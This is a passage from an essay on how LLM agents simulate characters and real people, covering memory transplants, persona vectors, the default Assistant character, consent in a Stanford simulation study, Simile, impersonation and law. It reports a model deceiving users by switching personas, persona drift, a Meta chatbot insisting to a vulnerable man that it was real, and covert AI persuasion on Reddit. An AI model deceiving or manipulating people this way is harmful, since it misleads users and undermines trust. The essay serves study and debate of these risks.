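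Interviewing a character before and after a change of model may not reveal what has changed. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* cites a study by Cartagena and Teixeira in which six leading models' safe behaviour in text did not carry over to their use of tools. A character might similarly describe herself in the same words under a new model but behave differently.

### Keep the model and swap the memories

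*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports the reverse experiment. The experiment started from the final state of a simulated world of 50 agents, which the paper labels authoritarian, and ran three versions of it for another 24 hours. One version was unchanged. In each of the other two, one agent kept its persona prompt but received another agent's memories and conversation history.

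The transplanted agents behaved like the agents whose memories they had received, and the persona prompt didn't restore their original behavior. The study compared the text each agent wrote before acting, using a measure of shared vocabulary that gives more weight to unusual words. Similarity to the memory donor rose from 0.01 to 0.47 for one agent and to 0.22 for the other. All 88 passages by the transplanted agents were closer to the donor's writing than to the same agent's writing in the unchanged world.

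Both accounts predict this result. On the engineering account, the character persisted because it was stored in the memory. On the simulator account, it persisted because a persona prompt is short, a conversation history is long, and a model continuing a long text in one voice will tend to keep that voice. Such copying would also produce shared vocabulary. A better test would transplant the memories without the conversation history, or first rewrite the memories as plain notes with no distinctive voice. The success of simulations built from bullet-point interview summaries suggests that content alone would preserve a good part of the character, at least for survey answers.

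This experiment somewhat weakens both accounts. Designers often treat the persona as the core of a character, but it mattered very little once the agent had a history.

### Take the memory away

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, justifies giving agents memory by comparing them to people, who lose their identity when their memory loss is severe enough. The Smallville interviews partly support this. Judges ranked the version without memory last, but not significantly below the crowdworkers.

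A model without memories still writes as a character, but it can't write as the Abigail who had met Rajiv. If it also has no other facts about the person, it writes as the generic respondent that Opus 5.5 produced in the distortion tests, and that character comes from the model.

The 2026 simulations have no memory system and take their memories from the transcript, which contains a person's account of a whole life. Their success shows that R can return everything when everything fits in the prompt. It's also good evidence against a strong version of the engineering account, in which a model needs written reflections to draw conclusions about a person.

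But these simulated people don't gain new experiences. Every call starts from the same transcript, so they never have to remember an invitation or keep a promise. The engineering account was about characters who keep accumulating memories, so a survey can't test it. The AI interviewer did have to follow a growing conversation, and it needed notes like Smallville's reflections.

### Two characters in one prompt

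Smallville gives each resident a separate memory stream and separate prompts, but a single prompt can hold two characters. Marks and colleagues gave a base model the start of a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the model's continuation, David had been quietly pursuing the same job and gave her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to keep track of two people with opposed aims, one of whom knew something the other didn't, with no software separating them.

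This supports the simulator account of where characters can come from, but it doesn't show that a model could keep 25 sets of secrets separate for two days.

One character in an instruction-tuned model may also influence another. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user offers the model one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a simple probability question, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, so the model had to continue the *user's* words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variations, it consistently favored the result that led to the task the Assistant would prefer, although that preference has no bearing on a coin toss. Its base model usually gave both results about the same probability. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak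 into other characters, but they also mention other explanations.

This leak is a practical problem for anyone simulating people. A simulated landlord and tenant are supposed to want different things. If the model tilts both of them towards the Assistant's preferences, their argument becomes less realistic, however carefully the software separates their memories.

Concordia does the opposite and spreads one character over many prompts. A component that summarises Alice's plans and one that describes her mood may each call the model separately, and Vezhnevets and colleagues say components can be thought of as sub-agents. The number of agents in the software therefore doesn't show how many characters the model is writing.

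### Why all 25 residents were polite

Smallville's residents had different personas, situations and memories, but nearly all of them were too polite. Their politeness probably came from something they shared, which could be the model, the retrieval function or the wording of the software's prompts. The software can explain some of their behavior, such as how Isabella's interests drifted after she agreed to other people's suggestions. It's harder to see why the retrieval function would make Mei formal with her husband.

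Research on the internals of tuned models makes it more likely that the character comes from the model itself. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the default character of three open models with 275 roles, from lawyers to ghosts. For each role, they had each model answer 240 questions under five different instructions, then averaged the network's internal activity over the answers that stayed in role. This gave each role a list of numbers, and the team looked for the directions along which the lists differed most.

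The main direction was almost the same in all three models. Consultants and reviewers were at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at the other. The default Assistant was near the consultants' end, 3% of the way in from the edge. In Llama, the traits closest to the default included "diplomatic", "generous" and "supportive", and the furthest included "petty", "sarcastic" and "flippant". Smallville's agents broadly had the first group of traits and lacked the second. Smallville ran on a different model, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. Running the same town on a base model would test it directly.

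### The default character that both accounts left out

The Smallville team and janus both noticed that tuning changes a model, but neither described the model as having a character of its own. The Smallville team treated it as a component that would play whoever the prompt described, and janus's simulator account was mainly about base models, which have no single default character.

Tuned models do have a character. According to Marks and colleagues, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found directions inside models in 2025 for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, which they called persona vectors. Pushing a model's internal activity along one of these directions produces the trait. Prompts and further training can also move a model along these directions. If that holds generally, writing a persona and training a model are two ways of adjusting the same thing.

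Tuning seems to have built the default character partly from helpful people already described in the training text. Lu and colleagues took the direction that separates the Assistant from other roles in two tuned models and applied it to their base versions. With it applied, the base models completed the phrase "My job is to" more often with supportive professions such as therapy and consulting, and less often with religious callings.

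An example with invented numbers shows why a default character would matter to a simulation. Suppose a base model gives a polite neighbour and a rude one equal probability, a tuned model starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the polite one, and each detail in the prompt is three times as likely if the neighbour is rude. One detail is enough to make the rude neighbour more likely in the base model. The tuned model needs five, because 3⁴ is 81, which is less than 99, and 3⁵ is 243. On these assumptions, a one-line description of a rude persona would usually still produce a polite resident, and a long transcript of rude behaviour would be much more likely to produce a rude one.

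The picture is too simple in at least two ways. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to claim that tuning only changes the starting odds. The picture also assumes that details add up steadily, but Lu and colleagues found that a model's position between the Assistant and other characters depended mostly on the latest message and much less on its earlier position.

That position can move a long way without anyone asking for it. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models they tested stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away from it when users described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. So training now provides a default character, but a conversation can move a model away from it.

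Ordinary roles may be the hardest to separate from a model's default Assistant persona. When Lu and colleagues asked models to be lawyers, researchers or economists, the models typically took on the job but still presented themselves as AI. When asked where it came from, a Qwen model playing an economist named the Alibaba laboratory that developed it. After the team pushed the model's internal activity away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. John Lin, a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, is much closer to the Assistant than a pirate is, so it may be difficult to tell whether a model is playing John or acting as the Assistant.

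Developers have reasons to strengthen the default Assistant character. Lu and colleagues tested a method that stops a model's internal activity from moving too far from that character. When requests relied on role-play, the method cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without making the models less capable, but it would probably also keep them from playing SimReddit's trolls convincingly.

### What is only a difference of words

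Part of the dispute is only about wording. An engineer who says that Isabella remembered the party and a simulator theorist who says that a sentence about the party conditioned the next token are describing the same event, and they would predict the same result if someone deleted the sentence. Similarly, when the memory is text, saying that the memory makes the character means the same as saying that the text does. Disagreements about continuity, agency and responsibility are harder to resolve by rewording, because they lead people to test, save or blame different things.

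On the engineering account, Isabella is the same character on the second day because she has the same memory stream. On the simulator account, each prompt creates a new character, and the second day's Isabella merely resembles the first day's. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) leans towards the second view. It describes memory as an attempt to simulate retained state in a model that has none, and warns that the same question with the same memories can still produce different answers. Park and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same interviews and survey questions twice, and it repeated only 79% of its answers, while the interviewees repeated 81% of theirs after two weeks. Opus 5.5 was much more consistent than people.

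Where the character comes from affects what a researcher should save. The *Emergence World* results suggest that running an archived memory stream on a newer model could bring back the same names and memories with very different behaviour. Anyone who wants to repeat the simulation therefore needs the original model and its sampling settings as well as the saved memories.

In 2023, neither side thought there was a real agent behind the characters. Shanahan and colleagues called it "role-play all the way down". Tuned models have reopened the question. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the network is an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it runs characters as an operating system runs programs, and any goals belong to the characters. In between, the network might only choose which character to run, but its choices would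 serve some purpose.

They illustrate the middle view with a model trained to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could do this by playing Alice, who is well informed, until the Olympics come up, and then switching to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Neither character lies, but the user is still deceived. If this could happen in a simulated town, searching the residents' memories would not reveal the deception.

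These views make different predictions. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a programmer's file. We would expect a model with steady aims of its own to show them outside a chat too. The coin tosses are evidence for the opposite view, because a pure predictor would not favour either result. The evidence doesn't settle the matter, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge.

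Shanahan and colleagues concede that the difference between acting and pretending to act begins to look unimportant once a character can send emails. Neither account makes the character responsible. The engineering account directs attention to whoever wrote the persona and decided what the software would store, while the simulator account directs it to whoever trained the model and supplied the text.

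The formula can help investigate a particular case. Suppose a simulated shopkeeper with an email account threatens a customer. An investigator could rerun the same moment many times, first without the memory of an earlier quarrel, then with a different persona, then with a different model. If the threats stop when the memory is removed, the investigator should ask who put it there, since a user can plant a false memory through conversation. If the threats occur with only one model, its developer should explain why. In either case, the person who gave the shopkeeper an email account would still bear some responsibility.

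## Consent, impersonation and misuse when the simulated person is real

The 1,052 Americans in the interview study are real people, so mistakes about them can do harm, unlike mistakes about the fictional Isabella Rodriguez. They also told an AI interviewer a good deal about their private lives. Park and colleagues worked with Stanford's ethics board for more than six months on what to tell participants before they agreed to take part.

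### What the participants agreed to

Participants learned that researchers would use their data to build AI models that simulate how they might behave or answer survey questions. Other researchers might later get access to the data and simulations, strictly for academic purposes. Software would replace names with pseudonyms, but the team warned that full anonymity is hard to achieve, that personal details could leak, and that future models might infer more from the same data than models could in 2024.

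Participants can withdraw at any time, even after finishing the study. The team promised to honour deletion requests for 25 years, as far as it can, and to tell participants about model advances that affect their privacy. The deletion promise therefore ends around 2049, when the youngest participants will be in their early forties.

The 2024 version of the paper described a plan for two levels of access to its "agent bank". Academics who signed an agreement would see combined results for fixed tasks such as the General Social Survey. Anyone who wanted individual simulations to answer new questions would have to state the purpose of the research and its possible harms to participants, and Stanford would log how they used the system. The team described a worst case in which somebody manipulates a simulation into making a defamatory statement and attributes it to the real person.

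The current version describes narrower access, in which academics can apply for participants' de-identified survey answers and the simulations' answers to the same surveys. Park and colleagues say they have not publicly released the interviews or the simulations built from them, and that nobody has used or will use either commercially. Fixed questions are much safer than open ones because a stranger can't keep questioning a simulation until its answers reveal who it represents.

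Removing names gives people only limited protection. The interviewer asked for a date of birth, and Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that date of birth, sex and postal code together identify 87% of Americans, though Philippe Golle later put the figure at 63%. The transcripts also describe people who signed no consent form. For example, one sample summary in the paper includes the participant's two marriages and two children who live elsewhere.

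### What consent can't settle in advance

When the interviewer asks Ruth, an invented participant, about religion, she says she would rather not discuss it. The interviewer has instructions not to force an answer if someone refuses for privacy reasons, so it moves on. Later she mentions that she gardens on Sunday mornings and that her sister no longer invites her for Easter.

A researcher now asks Ruth's simulation whether she has left the church she grew up in. Suppose that one in five people like Ruth has done so, that the gardening is four times as likely for someone who has left, that the missing invitation is three times as likely, and that the two hints are independent:

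odds that she has left = (0.2 / 0.8) × 4 × 3 = 3

chance that she has left = 3 / (1 + 3) = 75%

The survey allows only one answer, so the simulation's answer is that she has left. If 100 participants were in Ruth's position, the simulation would reveal something that 75 of them had declined to tell and make a false statement in the name of the other 25. A more accurate model would make fewer false statements but reveal more of what participants had declined to tell, so accuracy alone can't solve this problem.

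Ruth might also go back to church next year, but her simulation would still say that she had left, because it would be based on her transcript from the summer of 2024. If she withdrew, Stanford could delete the transcript but couldn't recall results that other people had already downloaded. Park and colleagues also trained a small model on participants' answers, and removing one person's influence from a trained model generally means retraining it. Retraining is a modest job with data from a thousand people, but it would be much more work for a company with data from millions.

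Ruth consented to this in one sense, because the team told her that models might infer more in future. Bioethicists call such an agreement broad consent. Someone who gives a sample to a genome bank accepts studies that nobody has thought of yet, and relies on a committee to judge each one. According to the 2024 version of the paper, its safeguards follow those of genome banks. The comparison works well in some ways, because a genome also becomes more revealing as science advances and contains information about relatives.

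But unlike a genome, a simulated person answers in the first person. A defender of simulation could rightly compare simulated answers to the guesses statisticians have made about people's opinions for decades, as long as everyone who sees the answers treats them as guesses. This is easy when results are combined, since Ruth's answer would change a percentage for 500 people by at most 0.2 points. Someone reading a sentence that begins "I left the church because" could much more easily mistake it for testimony, particularly if they know Ruth.

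### From a university study to a company

Joon Sung Park and his co-authors Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein founded Simile, which sells simulations of people to businesses. Another co-author, Robb Willer, owns part of it. Jonne Kamphorst, who joined the team for the revised version, co-founded a second company in the field, Prior Foundry. Park and colleagues declare that they designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before either company existed, and made the revisions afterwards. They also declare that Stanford holds all the data, and that participants consented only to its use in academic research.

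SiliconANGLE's *AI digital twin startup Simile raises $100M in funding* (2026) reported Simile's first large investment in February. By the end of July the company had raised another $200 million at a $2 billion valuation, according to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article. The pharmacy company CVS Health used 400,000 of Simile's "agentic twins" to study why patients don't take their medicine. Clients pay partly by the number of simulated people. Simile reports an accuracy of 85% to 99%, although Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, notes that these are the company's own figures.

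The Star also says that Simile built its initial model from two-hour interviews with 1,000 participants. This closely resembles the Stanford study, whose data Simile is not permitted to use. Simile may have run similar interviews of its own, or the reporter may have merged the study with the company's history. That would be an easy mistake, because Park tells the two as one story. In *Simulating Humans at Scale*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he describes the simulation of a thousand people as the test that made the founders comfortable offering a product. Neither account shows that Simile received the Stanford transcripts, and the paper's declaration is explicit, so a reporting mistake seems more likely to me than a breach of the terms.

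The terms restrict use of the data but not of what the founders learned from it. The interview script came from another project, the code is public, and anyone may cite the published accuracy figures, including in a sales pitch. Similarly, a company can profit from a medical trial's findings without owning the patients' records. Still, a participant who read "academic purposes" might not have expected their answers to help launch a business.

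In Latent Space's *Simulation*, Park says that Simile recruits participants "with consent, and with incentives" and invites them to have themselves represented. People are consulted less about the company's other sources of data. Daily Research News Online's *Prediction Tech Company Simile Launches with $100m* (2026) lists purchase records and published experiments among the training material, and Park told Latent Space that useful observational data can include text scraped from the web. He also told Sequoia Capital that Simile had talked with clients about using their customer records "in a responsible and ethical way", and mentioned 90 million customers at CVS. People who join a pharmacy's loyalty program probably don't expect their records to be used to simulate them.

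Simile also helps companies prepare for earnings calls by predicting what financial analysts will ask. The analysts who follow one company are a small, easily identified group, and their past questions are public. Predicting the group's questions is close to what a good press officer does. Selling a simulation of one named analyst would be closer to impersonation, and the public descriptions don't say that Simile does this.

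Park's long-term aim is to simulate all eight billion people. No company could interview them all, so most of the simulations would have to rely on what other people said. If Ruth refused to take part, there would be no interview transcript to misuse, but a model trained on people like her could still answer in her place.

### People who never agreed

Language models can easily imitate people who have published enough. Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writing, with his permission, and asked experts to pick out his real answer from four generated ones. The experts were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 2023, *Politico Magazine* reported that researchers in China, including a former student of the psychologist Martin Seligman, had built a chatbot from Seligman's writing without telling him. Seligman was impressed and shared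 it with his family, but the builders could not have been sure he would approve.

Reuters found in August 2025 that Meta's platforms hosted flirtatious chatbots imitating Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson and other celebrities without their permission. A Meta employee had made at least three of them.

According to court documents that the *Guardian* reported in early 2025, a Massachusetts man named James Florence stalked a university professor for years. He gave chatbots her job history, her husband's name and her home address, and instructed them to answer as her. When users asked where she lived, the chatbots could supply the address and invite them over. They could do this with only a short persona, without predicting her opinions or copying her voice.

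Employers may also simulate their employees. Viven, which launched in 2025, builds a digital twin of each employee from emails, messages and documents, so that colleagues can question it when the employee is away. Employees can see what others have asked their twin, which should discourage prying. It is less clear whether they can refuse to have a twin, since few people feel free to turn down a tool their manager has bought.

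In 2023, before most such copies existed, Patrick Lee and colleagues asked 20 people how they felt about eight imagined scenarios involving AI clones. Participants feared that a clone could exploit or displace them, which the researchers called doppelganger-phobia. They also worried that a clone would threaten their sense of being one distinct person, and that friends might grow attached to a clone that misrepresented them. The study was too small and hypothetical to show how common these fears are, but it does show that people object to more than fraud, since some of the scenarios would be unpleasant even if the clone behaved well.

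### Simulations of the dead

The interview study's consent terms run for 25 years and its oldest participant was 84, so some participants will die while researchers still hold their transcripts.

In "Generative Ghosts" (2024), Meredith Ringel Morris, a co-author of the Stanford papers, and Jed Brubaker discuss AI agents that represent dead people. These ghosts can produce new material, whereas earlier memorial chatbots mostly repeated what the person had left behind. Morris and Brubaker distinguish ghosts that people commission for themselves from those that others make. They also ask whether a ghost should speak as the dead person or only about them, and whether it should keep learning about the world after the death. Possible harms include prolonged grief, the exposure of secrets, and a second loss if the company running the service shuts it down.

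Whether it is acceptable to simulate a dead person depends heavily on who makes the simulation. In October 2024, Drew Crecente discovered a chatbot on Character.AI that used the name and school photograph of his daughter Jennifer, whom a former boyfriend had murdered in 2006. A stranger had made the chatbot and described her as a journalist. Users had held at least 69 chats with it. The company removed it after the family complained.

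In August 2025, the parents of Joaquin Oliver, who died in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, arranged for an AI version of him to give a television interview, in which it called for stricter gun laws. His parents knew him better than any company could, and may well be right about what he would say. But he was 17 when he died, and opinions change a good deal after that age. An AI that spoke only about him, rather than as him, could say what he believed in 2018 without claiming to know what he would believe now.

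### How often misuse happens

There is no reliable count of people simulated against their will. Nahema Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected about 200 media reports of generative AI misuse from January 2023 to March 2024. Imitating real people was among the most common tactics. Attempts to sway opinion made up 27% of the cases, and scams and fraud 18%. These shares cover only cases that journalists noticed, so they are weak evidence of how often misuse happens. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, but that total doesn't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't.

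Most of the famous frauds relied on voices or faces. The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee joined a video call with fake colleagues. In mid-2025 someone posing as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, contacted at least five officials, including three foreign ministers. According to a State Department cable, the impostor used AI to copy Rubio's writing style as well as his voice.

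Cloning a person's voice takes very little work. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the journalist Evan Ratliff said that he had recently cloned somebody's voice at their request and connected it to a phone line in about 15 minutes. The clone needed a minute or two of audio, and the only check he described was a box to tick stating that the speaker had agreed. Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four had no meaningful technical barrier to cloning someone without consent.

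Evidence on tailored persuasion is mixed. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the debates with a clear winner. Without those facts, it had no significant advantage. A much larger study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, with about 77,000 people in Britain, found that personalisation added less than one percentage point to the persuasive effect. Neither study gave the model data from a two-hour interview with the target, so they don't show how persuasive someone could become by rehearsing arguments on a detailed simulation of that person.

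From late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who hadn't agreed to it, posting more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a rape survivor. For others, a model first guessed the recipient's age, gender and politics from their past posts. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. Bouleimen and colleagues warned of this misuse.

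### The four risks of 2023

The Smallville team had listed four risks of generative agents in 2023:

- Users may form one-sided attachments to an agent. Agents should disclose that they are computer programs, and developers should keep them from behaviour such as returning declarations of love.
- An agent may guess wrongly about what a person wants. Developers should follow established design practice and study how errors reach users.
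- Agents may worsen deepfakes, misinformation and tailored persuasion. Platforms should log what goes in and what comes out.
- Designers may let agents displace people. Agents should never substitute for real human input.

Disclosure did little to protect Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey with cognitive difficulties after a stroke. Reuters reported that he exchanged romantic messages with a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie", which was based on an earlier character with the face of the celebrity Kendall Jenner. The app labelled the chat as AI, but the chatbot repeatedly told him it was real and gave him an address. He fell on his way there in March 2025 and died of his injuries. The label followed the Smallville paper's advice that agents should disclose that they are computational, but the chatbot's behaviour went against its advice that they should not act inappropriately,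 for example by returning a user's declarations of love.

Disclosure does even less for the person being simulated. In April 2023 the German magazine *Die Aktuelle* advertised an interview with the racing driver Michael Schumacher, who has not appeared in public since a skiing accident in 2013. The article eventually disclosed that a chatbot had written his answers, which corrected the reader's mistake but didn't give Schumacher back the choice of whether to speak.

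Logs are more useful because they would help a platform find out who made the chatbot of Jennifer Crecente, and Viven's version lets the simulated person check the questions. But they work only where a platform keeps them. Anyone can run a model with public weights at home, where the person misusing it controls the only log. A full log also creates a new privacy risk, since it records everything that people asked about Ruth.

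Smallville had taken about a year to build, and the team hoped that this effort would also deter some people. That barrier has mostly gone. The newest simulations of real people need only a transcript and a short instruction, and Florence's chatbots needed even less.

Simile now raises the fourth risk, because its customers use it to run studies faster and more cheaply than with human panels. This use follows the 2023 advice only if they then study real people.

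The list covers only risks to people who use an agent or are targeted by one, not risks to the person an agent represents. That omission was reasonable when all 25 residents were invented. The 2024 paper partly addressed it by warning about defamation.

### Which laws reach a simulation made of text

Most new laws about digital copies protect faces and voices. A chatbot that gives Ruth's opinions in plain text has neither.

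| Law or bill | What it covers | Does it reach a text-only simulation of someone's opinions? |
|---|---|---|
| US NO FAKES bill (2025 version) | Realistic copies of a voice or visual likeness | No |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act (2024) | Name, photograph, voice and likeness | Only through use of the name |
| California's consumer privacy law | Personal information, including inferences about attitudes | Partly, if a large business holds it |
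| Denmark's likeness bill (2025 draft) | Realistic imitations of appearance, voice or performance | No |
| EU data protection law | Any information about an identifiable living person | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Disclosure by chatbots, labels on deepfakes | Users must learn that it is AI |

The NO FAKES bill, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would give everyone a right over digital replicas of themselves, which it defines as highly realistic representations of a voice or visual likeness in a recording, image or video. The Danish government's draft has a similar limit, though its protection would last for 50 years after death. Either proposal could have helped Taylor Swift with generated pictures of her, but neither would cover a chatbot that produces only text.

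State laws on the commercial use of a person's identity usually protect the name as well, so a company that advertised "Ask Ruth" might need her permission. It could avoid this by calling the simulation Participant 412. California's privacy law also counts as personal information the inferences a business draws to build a profile of someone's preferences and attitudes. Residents can ask to see these inferences, but they can only ask a business to delete what it collected from them. The law doesn't apply to nonprofits such as Stanford.

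European data protection law has the widest reach, covering opinions and guesses as well as facts. It gives special protection to data about politics, religion and health, and in 2022 the EU's highest court held that this protection extends to information that reveals such things indirectly. People can withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, demand corrections and often deletion, with exceptions for research. In 2025 a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, complained under the law's accuracy rule that ChatGPT had falsely described him as the murderer of his own children.

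The law exempts purely personal activity, so it may not cover someone who privately builds a chatbot of a former partner. It also doesn't protect the dead, although individual countries can. Denmark applies its data protection rules for ten years after death.

The AI Act's transparency rules, due to apply from August 2026, require chatbots to make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers images, audio and video but not text. A separate rule requires labels on generated text about matters of public interest, but exempts text that a human editor has reviewed and taken responsibility for, so a magazine could publish an invented interview without a label.

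Older laws sometimes offer better protection. Schumacher's family obtained €200,000 from the publisher of *Die Aktuelle* under German personality rights law. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that an altered quotation can be defamatory if it materially changes what the speaker meant. Ordinary stalking law covered Florence's conduct. But these remedies are available only after the harm, and they require a publication, a damaged reputation or a campaign of harassment.

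Ruth would have trouble using any of them because she is an American in an American university's study, nobody has published her simulation's answer, and that answer may be true. The consent terms, the ethics board that approved them, and Stanford's decision not to share her transcript protect her instead.
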